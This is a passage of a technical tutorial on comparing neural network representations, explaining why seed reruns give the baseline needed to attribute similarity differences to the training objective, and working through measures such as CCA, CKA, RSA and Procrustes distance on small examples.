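# Using representation similarity to tell the effect of a training objective from the effect of the random seed

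## What is compared, and why reruns are needed

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces a number, its activation, for every input. Researchers often examine these activations as well as the output to find out what a network has learned. A common method is to run two networks on the same inputs, record the activations of a layer in each, and compute a score for how similar the two sets of activations are.

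Such scores can help to show how a training objective affects a network. The training objective is the quantity that training optimises, such as how well the network predicts the next word or how often it correctly names the object in a picture. Two networks trained on different objectives will differ internally, but so will two networks trained on the same objective from different random starting weights. The similarity between networks with different objectives therefore has to be compared with the similarity between networks from repeated runs of the same training, each started from different random weights.

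### A layer as a matrix

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of more than 50 ways to compare networks, define the representation of a network at a given layer as a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. Suppose the inputs are four photographs and the layer has three units. With invented numbers, two networks A and B might give this:

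| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | A, unit 3 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 | B, unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| truck | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

In network A, unit 1 is high for animals, unit 2 is high for vehicles, and unit 3 is higher for the dog and the truck than for the cat and the car, so it may reflect size. Network B has the same columns in a different order, so comparing unit 1 of A with unit 1 of B would show little similarity. The order doesn't matter, because swapping two units within a layer, along with their outgoing connections, doesn't change what the network computes.

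Reordering the units of one network is not always enough to match them to the units of another. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1, but the worst had correlations of about 0.3, so some units had no close counterpart. One explanation they offer is that two networks may represent the same features with different numbers of units. For example, if one network has six units for human faces and the other has five, a one-to-one pairing leaves one unit unmatched.

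The same pattern is stronger in language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, again with different random starting weights. They ran the versions on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and found each unit's most correlated match in each of the other versions. They counted a unit as universal if the average of those correlations exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 units passed. In the small model about 4% did, though *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that this difference could come from the baseline, which may rise as models grow. In both sizes, the great majority of units had no close counterpart.

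Reordering the units doesn't change the distances between rows. In the table above, the straight-line distance from the cat's row to the dog's is 0.42, and to the car's it is 1.14, in both network A and network B. Rotating all the points together wouldn't change these distances either. Many comparison methods therefore compare which inputs a layer places close together, rather than comparing single units.

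### Objectives, seeds and reruns

Training begins with random weights and usually presents the data in a random order. The random seed is a number that determines these choices, so using the same seed again reproduces the same training. A rerun is a second network trained with a new seed, and therefore new random choices, but with the same architecture, data and objective and otherwise in exactly the same way.

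Reruns tend to perform equally well at their task, but this does not show that they have the same internal representations. The four image classifiers of Li and colleagues correctly classified 58.65% to 58.84% of test images, yet some of their units had no match in the other networks.

Besides the seed, two networks can differ in size, data, data order, optimiser and objective. Gurnee and colleagues assume that changing the seed is the smallest of these changes, and use it to set a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect when something larger changes. The method depends on this assumption. If two networks with the same objective agree only to a certain degree, we should not expect networks with different objectives to agree more, and we should not attribute to the objective any disagreement that also appears between reruns.

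### Why a score of 0.7 means nothing by itself

A similarity measure is a formula that takes two representations of the same inputs and returns one number. On many measures, a score of 1 means the representations match perfectly, apart from changes that by design don't affect the score, such as a reordering of units. These changes are called the measure's invariances.

Similarity scores are easy to interpret only at the extremes. Klabunde and colleagues warn that scores in between have no intuitive meaning, partly because a score need not change in proportion to what it measures. Their example is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. A value of 0.95 looks close to perfect but corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. Researchers also have not agreed on what a similarity score should measure. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which proposed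 the widely used measure CKA (centred kernel alignment, a score for how far two networks agree on which inputs are alike), calls measuring similarity an ill-defined problem.

Suppose a researcher trains one network to predict the next word and another to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and their representations at a middle layer have a similarity score of 0.7. Whether that is high or low depends on how similar the representations are when each network is retrained on the same objective with a different random seed.

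- **Reruns score 0.95.** Two next-word networks with different seeds agree almost perfectly, and so do two grammar networks. Changing the seed costs 0.05 and changing the objective as well costs 0.30. Most of the difference between the two original networks goes with the objective.
- **Reruns score 0.70.** Two next-word networks differ from each other as much as either differs from a grammar network. Given 0.7 alone, a researcher could have written that grammar training reshapes the layer. The reruns take away the grounds for saying so.

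The seed baseline is the average similarity score among reruns, and the between-objective similarity is the average score across objectives. If the two are equal, the objective may still have had an effect. It may have changed something the measure does not detect, or its effect may be small compared with the variation between seeds.

The results of one real study are close to the first case. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, trained small two-layer transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on an artificial language with 13 words. Some networks learned to predict the next token and others to judge grammaticality. The researchers tabulated the distances between each network's representations of every pair of sentences, then correlated the tables. The correlation between the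 two objectives was about 0.08 in both layers. Among ten reruns of each objective, it was 0.71 for the prediction networks and 0.76 to 0.78 for the grammar networks. Without the reruns, the low correlation between objectives might have reflected only how much small networks trained on small data vary from run to run.

Other results are closer to the second case. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) compared image networks trained to estimate different spatial properties of a scene. In the early and middle layers, most of these networks were almost as similar to each other as reruns trained on the same property with different random seeds.

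Researchers also can't reuse a seed baseline from someone else's experiment, because the similarity between reruns can vary with the objective. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on one set of artificial images to report an object's shape, texture or colour, with five runs per task. Two shape networks had a similarity score of 0.62, while two texture networks scored only 0.41 with the same images, architectures and measure. A score of 0.5 between networks trained on different objectives would be below the shape baseline but above the texture baseline, so each objective needs its own reruns.

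Low similarity between reruns is also harder to interpret than high similarity. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) reported that reruns of image networks were less alike than people expected, but left open whether the networks had learned different things or the measure was bad. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) gives a reason to suspect the measure. Under PWCCA, which scores how well two representations match after linear transformation, the seventh layers of two reruns were less similar to each other than the seventh layer was to any other layer of its own network. CKA gave a more sensible ordering for the same networks. Using one measure for both sides of the comparison helps because its faults then affect both, but if it finds almost no similarity between reruns, a change of objective can't lower the score much further.

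### Three things to hold a score against

Reruns are one of three reference points in common use, and each goes with a different question.

Comparing unrelated representations gives a baseline for judging whether two networks are similar at all. With a limited number of inputs, even two matrices with nothing in common usually score above zero. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) call a score "uninterpretable without a baseline". To obtain one, they shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that the cat's row in one network is now paired with the truck's in the other, and compute the score again. The new score measures chance similarity. On many measures it grows with the number of units, so wide layers can look alike by chance. A score above this baseline shows that the networks share something, but not that they share as much as they would have if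 trained with the same objective.

Untrained networks, whose weights are still random, help show how much of the similarity comes from learning, because architecture and images alone produce a good deal of it. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment, two untrained networks scored 0.62 against each other, as high as two shape networks, and a network trained on one task was closer to an untrained network than to one trained on another task. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) found that even after long training, a network's first layer can score nearly 1 by CKA against its untrained counterpart. A high score in an early layer may therefore have little to do with either network's objective. Comparisons with untrained networks also need care in the details. Some studies have reported that untrained networks match activity in the brain's primary visual cortex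 better than trained ones, and *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traces one such result to a convention for normalising activations inside the network.

Of the three, only reruns help isolate the effect of the objective. Two reruns have learned the same task and differ only in their seed, so the seed accounts for any disagreement between them. If networks trained on different objectives disagree by more than that, the excess must have another cause.

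In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke down the representations of 162 vision networks into 50 dimensions each and scored how consistently each dimension turned up in the other networks, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect recurrence). The trained networks averaged 0.196. Random noise scored 0.030 against them and untrained networks 0.047, so the trained networks share something well above chance, and most of it comes from training. The untrained networks scored higher among themselves, at 0.223, but what they share is largely different. It is less clear how high the trained networks could have scored. The researchers used a ceiling of 0.84, the median agreement when they repeated the breakdown on the same network, but they acknowledge that retraining the networks would probably give a lower ceiling. Until someone does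 so, the gap between 0.196 and the ceiling mixes the effects of different objectives, data and architectures with that of the seed.

### What people conclude from the contrast

Suppose that, after the reruns, the between-objective similarity is clearly below the seed baseline. People draw three conclusions from this result, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that **the objective changes the representation**. Supporting it requires enough reruns to rule out a fluke, and the objective must be the only thing that changed. The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the prediction networks were trained only on grammatical sentences, while the grammar networks had to be trained on ungrammatical ones too. The researchers say that their comparison does not isolate the objective from the rest of the training, so the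 large gap between 0.08 and 0.7 can strictly be attributed only to the difference between the two training regimes.

A gap in similarity scores does not by itself support the stronger conclusion that **the networks learned different information**, though Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) draw it directly from the gap in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. Multiplying the animal unit in the table above by ten changes every distance between an animal and a vehicle, but the layer still holds exactly the same information. Representations can also be similar when the information in them differs. Hermann and Lampinen trained some networks to report both an easy feature of the input and a difficult one. These networks' representations closely resembled those of networks trained on the easy feature alone, even though they also carried the difficult one. To support a claim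 about information, a researcher has to test what can be read out of each layer, for instance by training a simple classifier on its activations.

The strongest conclusion is that **the networks compute differently**. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish several kinds of sameness. Two networks can give the same outputs for the same inputs, reach those outputs by the same steps, hold the same information along the way, or contain individual parts that do the same job. Two transformers that both sort strings correctly may use different algorithms. Representation similarity scores are most direct as evidence about the information held along the way, but even there they are only partial evidence. Klabunde and colleagues note that similar representations can lead to different outputs, and that different representations can lead to similar outputs. A claim about computation therefore requires evidence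 about what the networks do: whether they make the same mistakes, whether a part of one still works inside the other, and how the output changes when someone deliberately alters the activations.

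## Building the set of networks to compare

The simplest set of networks to compare is a grid with one row for each objective and one column for each seed. With two objectives, say next-word prediction and grammaticality judgement, and five seeds, the grid holds ten networks, which form 45 pairs. Ten of these pairs contain two prediction networks, and another ten contain two grammar networks. These 20 same-objective pairs give the seed baseline. The other 25 pairs each contain one network of each kind, and the average score of these pairs is the between-objective similarity.

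| Seeds per objective | Networks to train | Same-objective pairs | Cross-objective pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 20 | 90 | 100 |

With one seed per objective, there is no baseline because no two networks share an objective. Two seeds give each objective a single rerun score, which is not enough to estimate how much rerun scores vary. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of networks, but the pairs are not independent. In the five-seed grid, each network belongs to 9 of the 45 pairs, so one unusual network shifts a fifth of the scores. The number of seeds needed for a statistical test therefore depends on the number of networks, not the number of pairs.

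Training sometimes produces an unusual network. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended Pythia, a family of openly released language models, to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable weights). Two of the ten largest networks had sudden spikes in their training loss and ended with test accuracies more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. A failed run lowers the baseline for its objective and can hide a real difference between objectives. A researcher who wants to exclude such runs should fix the rule before computing any similarity scores, because it is easy to drop whichever networks narrow the gap once the scores are known.

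### What to change from one rerun to the next

A seed controls the starting weights and the order of the training data. It may also control dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, and random changes to the inputs, such as cropping images. Some randomness remains even when the seed is fixed, because processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding errors build up over a long training run.

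It is hard to vary one source of randomness and hold the rest fixed. Besides the ordinary reruns, van der Wal and colleagues released three 160-million-parameter networks meant to differ from the original only in starting weights, and three meant to differ only in data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared the two groups and concluded that data order may matter somewhat more than starting weights for how different kinds of text contribute during training. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examined the released files and found that the first group's weights differed from the original network's at step 0 but matched them exactly by step 1, so something had reset them. The first group therefore didn't train from different starting weights, and the comparison can't show that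 starting weights matter less.

These mislabelled networks had the same starting weights and data order as the original. They differed from it mainly in their first gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights), which the optimiser had kept in memory from before the reset. Yet by the end of training, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of networks trained on differently ordered data.

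Tang and colleagues also retrained the original network with the same seeds and the same version of the training code, but on 8 processors instead of 32. They tested how close the two networks were using subliminal learning, in which a "student" network picks up a preference, for instance for dogs, by training on number sequences generated by a "teacher" network with that preference. A preference normally passes most easily between copies of the same network, but it passed between the original and the retrained network only about as well as between networks with the same starting weights and different data orders.

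A small disturbance early in training can thus change the final network as much as reshuffling the dataset would. For a seed baseline, it is practical to vary everything arbitrary at once, giving each rerun new starting weights and a new data order and leaving dropout and hardware noise free to vary. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the two main sources, starting weights and data order, each contributed to the differences between fine-tuned language models. Separating them is useful only if the question is which has the larger effect.

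The software, however, should stay the same across the grid. Tang and colleagues retrained the same network with a newer version of the training code, and it developed quite differently. They later discovered that the two versions lowered the learning rate (the size of each training step) on different schedules, so the sum of the learning rates over training was about 6% higher in the newer version. If all the networks for one objective were trained with the old code and all those for the other with the new, a difference caused by the code would look like an effect of the objective.

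### Matched seeds

Networks with different objectives can start from identical weights if they have the same architecture. Voita and colleagues used the same starting weights when they compared translation, next-word prediction and masked-word prediction, where the network fills in words removed from a sentence. For their seed baseline, they trained networks on each objective again from other starting weights.

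The comparison is uneven because the cross-objective pairs share their starting weights and the reruns do not. If training leaves some trace of those weights, the shared start makes the cross-objective pairs more alike, and the measured gap between them and the reruns is too small. Voita and colleagues still found that the objective made a much larger difference than the seed, so the unevenness does not threaten their conclusion. If they had found no gap, they could not have told whether the objective had no effect or the shared start had hidden it.

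The reverse arrangement is more dangerous. In it, the reruns of each objective share their starting weights and differ only in data order, while the two objectives start from different weights. This makes the baseline similarity too high, so some of the ordinary variation between seeds is mistaken for an effect of the objective.

How much the starting weights matter seems to depend on the networks. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with Pythia networks trained on different data orders, 47% of students with the same starting weights as their teacher preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, compared with 19% of students with different starting weights. In a second family of models, trained on different text collections, the figure was 37% in both cases. These percentages measure how well a preference passes between networks, so they are only indirect evidence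 about representations, but they are reason enough not to assume that the starting weights have no lasting effect.

A simple solution is to train a full grid of networks, with both objectives using the same five sets of starting weights. Of the 25 cross-objective pairs, 5 then share starting weights and 20 do not. Those 20 can be compared fairly with the 20 same-objective pairs, none of which share starting weights either. The difference in similarity between the 5 matched and 20 unmatched cross-objective pairs shows the effect of sharing starting weights.

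### What changes along with the objective

Changing the objective usually changes other things too. The general remedy is to add a row to the grid that changes the other thing but keeps the objective. In the artificial-language study by Yang and colleagues, for example, the grammar networks were trained on a mixture of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. An extra row of prediction networks trained on the same mixture would show how much of the gap between the two kinds of network comes from the sentences. If these networks were as similar to the original prediction networks as reruns of the originals are, the sentences could not explain the gap by themselves.

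Two classification tasks may differ in how many categories they have as well as in what the categories describe, and telling 800 categories apart takes more detail from an image than telling 8 apart. To control for this, the researcher can choose tasks with equal numbers of categories, or train extra networks on the task with more categories after merging them at random until the numbers match.

Objectives can also differ in how much of the input the network may use. In Voita and colleagues' comparison, a next-word network builds its representation of a word from that word and the ones before it, while the translation and masked-word networks use the whole sentence. The latter two were closer to each other than to the next-word network, and the researchers suggest that access to the whole sentence may be one reason. Comparing the translation and masked-word networks therefore isolates the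 effect of the objective better, but not completely, because masked-word training also replaces some of the input words with a blank or a random word. To separate the effect of access from that of the objective, one could train masked-word networks that, like the next-word network, cannot use later words.

The length of training affects the baseline similarity between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often networks with different seeds gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 after around 1,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Networks trained on two objectives could therefore differ only because their training stopped at different points. Using the same number of steps, batch size and learning-rate schedule for both removes the obvious differences.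 Saving the networks at several points during training also lets the researcher check whether the gap between objectives depends on when training stops.

After the same amount of training, one task may be nearly solved while the other is still improving, and a half-trained network may differ from a fully trained one whatever its objective. Stopping each network at the same accuracy would fix this but make the training lengths unequal, so it is best to compare the networks both ways and check whether the difference between objectives remains. Equal accuracy is also an imperfect control when the tasks differ in difficulty, since 90% correct is much harder to reach with 800 categories than with 8.

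### An experiment that changes the task and keeps the images

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) asked whether networks become similar because they train on the same data or because they learn the same task. The two causes are hard to separate because a new task normally comes with new data. The researchers avoided this problem by using ColorShapeDigit800K, a set of images that each have a colour and contain a geometric shape and a digit. The same images can train one network to name the shape and another to name the digit.

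They defined three levels of overlap between the tasks of two networks:

| Overlap level | Labels for the first network | Labels for the second network | Number of categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shape | digit | 8 and 10 |
| 2 | shape and digit | shape and colour | 80 and 80 |
| 2 | shape and digit | digit and colour | 80 and 100 |
| 2 | shape and colour | digit and colour | 80 and 100 |
| 3 | shape, digit and colour | shape, digit and colour | 800 and 800 |

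At level 1 the labels have nothing in common, at level 2 they share one of two attributes, and at level 3 they are identical. Every network was a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, and the researchers trained each kind with ten seeds. They scored the pairs mainly with CKA, using images from the set and three other image collections.

CKA rose with the overlap between tasks. The training images were always the same, so they cannot explain the rise. Differences in accuracy probably don't explain it either, because average accuracy was between 98.5% and 99.5% for every set of labels.

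In separate experiments, the researchers kept the task the same and varied the share of training examples that two networks had in common. They tested image classifiers, small language models, and networks that compress and reconstruct images. CKA generally rose with this share as well, with some exceptions among the reconstruction networks. In a third set of experiments, they gave the two networks more categories in common, which increased the overlap in both tasks and data.

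To compare the three, they calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 for both together. Mutual information measures how reliably CKA follows overlap, not how much CKA changes, so a small but very regular rise can score higher than a large, noisy one. The task figure also comes from ResNet-18s on one set of images, while the data figure averages over several architectures and datasets. For both reasons, these figures don't show that the task matters about one and a half times as much as the data.

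The combined experiment also had exceptions on two of the standard image collections, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. There, networks with fewer categories in common were more alike when tested on the kind of images they had trained on. The researchers attribute this to a wider spread of values in the networks with more overlap. That explanation is doubtful because CKA divides out each representation's overall scale, so a wider spread alone should not lower the CKA score.

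The researchers acknowledge that they relied mainly on CKA, whose scores are hard to interpret, used small networks, and compared only networks with the same architecture. The design has two other limits. The number of categories rises with the overlap, from 8 or 10 at level 1 to 800 at level 3, so finer labels could account for part of the trend. Also, only the level 3 pairs have identical labels, although Hermann and Lampinen's results showed that each set of labels needs its own seed baseline. The existing ten shape networks and ten digit networks form 90 same-objective pairs, and scoring them would show how far the level 1 similarity falls below the similarity between reruns.

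The ColorShapeDigit800K networks were all trained to classify images with the same loss function, and only the labels differed. The study's result may therefore not carry over to broader changes in objective, such as from classifying images to reconstructing them.

### Reruns of fine-tuned networks

Many networks are first pretrained on a general objective, such as predicting words in a large collection of text, and then fine-tuned for a shorter period on a specific task. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one copy of a pretrained model to judge grammaticality and another to detect sentiment, and asks whether the choice of task changed the middle layers. To measure the effect of the seed, the researcher should start from the same checkpoint (the saved pretrained weights) and repeat only the fine-tuning, with a new data order and new random weights in any layer added for the task.

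Reruns that also repeat the pretraining would give a misleading baseline. The grammar and sentiment networks share most of their training, whereas two grammar networks built on separately pretrained models share none. The grammar and sentiment networks could easily be the more similar pair, in which case the researcher would wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning task made no difference.

Shared training makes networks more alike. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained groups of small language models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately, each with the data in a different order. The later they separated, the less their predictions disagreed. Fine-tuning several copies of one checkpoint is a similar case of late separation, although the researchers kept the same objective throughout and compared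 predictions rather than representations.

Repeating the pretraining tests whether the fine-tuning task would have the same effect on a different pretrained model. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes conclusions about one trained model from conclusions about the procedure that produced it. Even a hundred fine-tunings of a single checkpoint can support conclusions only about that checkpoint, not about the pretraining procedure.

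Their experiment shows why the two levels need to be kept separate. They pretrained 25 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, and tested how closely each copy's handling of pronouns followed the actual gender balance of occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. They then trained each copy a little further on text with the gendered pronouns randomly swapped, and the range became 0.0 to 0.4. Because the ranges overlap, comparing a single network from each group could have shown no reduction in the correlation, or even an increase. When they compared each network with its own earlier version, however, the correlation had fallen in most of them, and the average had dropped from 0.42 to 0.26.

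A nested design includes variation from both pretraining and fine-tuning. One of the collections in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* has ten pretrained BERT models, each fine-tuned with ten different seeds. Of the 4,950 pairs among these 100 networks, 450 share a pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning, while the other 4,500 also differ in pretraining. To study the effect of the fine-tuning task, a researcher can fine-tune each pretrained model several times on each task. They can then compare pairs fine-tuned on different tasks with pairs fine-tuned on the same task, using only pairs that share a pretrained model. Repeating this for all ten models shows whether the result holds across pretrained models.

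### Using networks that others have trained

Pretraining a whole grid often takes too much compute. Each of the 25 BERT models took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, so a grid of two objectives and five seeds at that size would take 45 days on the same chips. Several groups have released sets of reruns that can supply part of a grid. These include the BERT models, PolyPythias, DataDecide (which varies the training text), and Delphi (a 2026 release by the open research project Marin). Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used DataDecide and Delphi.

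| Set of networks | Objective | Seeds | Sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | mainly masked-word prediction | 25 | one size, 12 layers |
| PolyPythias | next-token prediction | 10 per size | 14 million to 410 million parameters |
| DataDecide | next-token prediction | 3 per size | 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters |
| Delphi | next-token prediction | 3 at each of eleven sizes | 447 million to 9.7 billion parameters |

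None of these sets includes networks trained on different objectives, which the grid requires. MultiBERTs learned to predict masked words and PolyPythias to predict the next word, but the two sets also differ in training text, architecture and tokenization, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the objective. Each set can provide one row of the grid. The researcher runs the released networks on the chosen inputs, calculates their seed baseline with the chosen measure, and trains only the networks for the second objective.

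The second row has to follow the first row's recipe closely. PolyPythias includes the shuffled training data for its seeds, and the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* points to programs that rebuild its training text exactly from public sources. Small differences can still arise, as when Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more BERT models from scratch on the text with swapped pronouns and masked 20 words per passage instead of the 80 used for the original models. Given Tang and colleagues' experience with the learning rate, it is also sensible to retrain at least one released network on one's own equipment. If the copy resembles the released networks as closely as they resemble each other, the change of equipment is unlikely to explain a difference between the rows.

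The released sets are enough for questions about fine-tuning, because each pretrained network can be fine-tuned on every task, which gives a nested design without any new pretraining. They also make it possible to check whether a finding from one network is specific to its seed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) first traced how parts of two Pythia models came to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words, then repeated the analysis on nine other seeds of the smaller model at all 154 saved checkpoints.

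Another way to save money is to train the whole grid at a small size. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the representations of small and large models developed along similar lines during training, which suggests that the pattern found in small networks may carry over to large ones. However, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between the predictions of similar networks shrinks by roughly 17% to 37% for every tenfold increase in size, so a baseline from small networks would probably overstate how much large ones differ from seed to seed.

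A study that requires large networks can train a few extra seeds for just its most important comparison. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examined whether language models benefit from a first stage of training on artificial symbol sequences. Repeating every experiment with 3-billion-parameter models was too expensive, so the researchers trained three seeds only for the setting that mattered most to their conclusions. The average gain across practical tasks was nearly the same for each seed (1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points). On a grammar test, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so with a single seed it could have looked either harmful or helpful.

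## Choosing a similarity measure

The researcher needs a measure of how similar a layer in one network is to a layer in another, and uses it to compute both the seed baseline and the similarity between networks trained on different objectives. Some measures are much more sensitive than others to differences caused by the seed, so a gap between objectives can be large under one measure and absent under another.

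### Which differences should count

Klabunde and colleagues list the invariances, or changes that leave the score unaffected, that researchers most often want a measure to have:

- **Reordering** the units.
- **Rotating** all the points together.
- **Rescaling** the whole layer by one factor, which keeps the angles and the relative distances.
- **Shifting** a unit's activations by a constant. Many measures remove such shifts by first subtracting each unit's average, a step known as centring.
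- **Any invertible linear transformation**, meaning any mixing of the units that another mixing could undo. This includes rotation, but also stretching the points in one direction and squashing them in another.

Researchers disagree mainly about whether a similarity measure should ignore transformations that stretch the activations more in some directions than in others. One argument for ignoring them is that the next layer's weights could undo the stretching and leave the output unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* argues against ignoring them because stretching affects training, since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the activations vary most. It also argues that repeated training runs tend to agree on these directions, so how much the activations vary in each direction is a consistent product of training.

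A small example shows what is at stake. Networks A and B each have two units, and the numbers are already centred:

| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| dog | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| car | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| truck | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

In networks A and B, unit 1 separates animals from vehicles and unit 2 separates small things from large ones, so the two layers hold the same information. But the animal–vehicle distinction accounts for 80% of the variance in A and 20% in B.

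### The main measures on one example

**CCA**, canonical correlation analysis, looks for a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of B's units that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This gives a list of correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, …, one for each unit in the narrower layer, and the usual score is their average:

CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

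In the example, A's unit 1 is exactly twice B's unit 1, and A's unit 2 is exactly half B's unit 2. Both pairs therefore have a correlation of 1, and the CCA score is 1. No invertible linear transformation can change a CCA score. But CCA weights every direction equally, including directions with hardly any variance, which may be mostly noise.

Two variants are designed to reduce the influence of noise. **SVCCA** first finds the principal components of each layer, the directions along which its activations vary most. It keeps enough of them to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%, and then averages the correlations as before. In the example, reaching 99% takes both components, so the score is again 1. With a threshold of 80%, A would keep only the animal–vehicle direction and B only the size direction, and the score would drop to 0.

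**PWCCA** keeps all the directions but takes a weighted average:

PWCCA = (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …) / (α₁ + α₂ + …)

The weight αᵢ is larger when the i-th weighted sum lines up closely with the activations of the first network's units. It is the sum of the absolute values of the dot products between that weighted sum and each unit's activations. Because the weights come from one network only, swapping the two networks can change the score. Here both correlations are 1, so the weights make no difference and PWCCA is 1 too.

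**Linear CKA** begins with a table for each network of how alike the inputs are. The entry for two inputs is the dot product of their rows: multiply the rows unit by unit and add the results. If K is the table for network A and L the table for network B, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over every entry in the table. For the example, the steps are:

1. In A, the cat's dot product with itself is 2×2 + 1×1 = 5. With the dog it is 2×2 + 1×(−1) = 3, with the car −3, and with the truck −5. In B the same four entries are 5, −3, 3 and −5.
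2. Multiplying the matching entries gives 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32. The rows for the dog, car and truck also give 32 each, so the top of the fraction is 128.
3. The squares of the entries in each row add up to 25 + 9 + 9 + 25 = 68 in either network, or 272 for the whole table. The bottom of the fraction is √272 × √272 = 272.
4. CKA is 128 / 272, or about 0.47.

Both networks represent a cat and a truck very differently, but the cat is closer to the dog in one network and closer to the car in the other. If B had been a rotated copy of A, the two tables would have been identical and the score would have been 1.

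An equivalent formula works from the units instead of the inputs. If X and Y are the two centred matrices and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, then CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖). In terms of principal components, CKA adds up the squared overlaps between the components of one network and those of the other. CCA does the same if its correlations are squared before averaging, but it gives every overlap the same weight, while CKA multiplies each by the variances of the two components. In the example, the weights are 16 × 4 for the animal–vehicle direction and 4 × 16 for size, which again add up to 128.

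Nonlinear versions of CKA replace the dot product with another measure of how alike two inputs are. The RBF kernel, a common choice, has a setting that controls how much small distances count compared with large ones.

**RSA**, which Yang and colleagues used on their artificial language, also compares two tables, but it correlates the distances between pairs of inputs in one table with those in the other. In A, the cat is 2 from the dog, 4 from the car and 4.47 from the truck. In B, it is 4 from the dog, 2 from the car and 4.47 from the truck. Across all six pairs of inputs, the ordinary correlation is −0.16, while the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, is 0.5. Published studies use both versions, so an RSA score is incomplete without its settings. The score also depends on the choice of distance. Rotation leaves straight-line distances unchanged, but it can change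 another popular distance, one minus the correlation between two rows, because that correlation subtracts each row's average over the units.

**Procrustes distance** is the distance that remains after rotating one set of points onto the other as closely as possible (reflections are allowed too):

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2S

Here S is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which measures the best achievable overlap between the two sets of points. Researchers normally centre both matrices and scale them so that ‖X‖ and ‖Y‖ equal 1. In the example S is then 0.8, so d² = 0.4 and d is about 0.63, where 0 is a perfect match and 1.41 is the maximum. Both layers need the same number of units, so the narrower one may need extra columns of zeros.

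**Mutual nearest neighbours** takes each input in turn, finds the k inputs closest to it in each network, and calculates what share of them the two networks have in common:

score = average over inputs of (number of shared neighbours) / k

With k = 1, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog in A and the car in B. None of the four inputs has the same nearest neighbour in A and B, so the score is 0. Jaccard similarity, a related measure, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs across both lists. Neither measure depends on how far apart distant groups of inputs are.

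The same pair of layers thus gets every verdict from identical to completely different:

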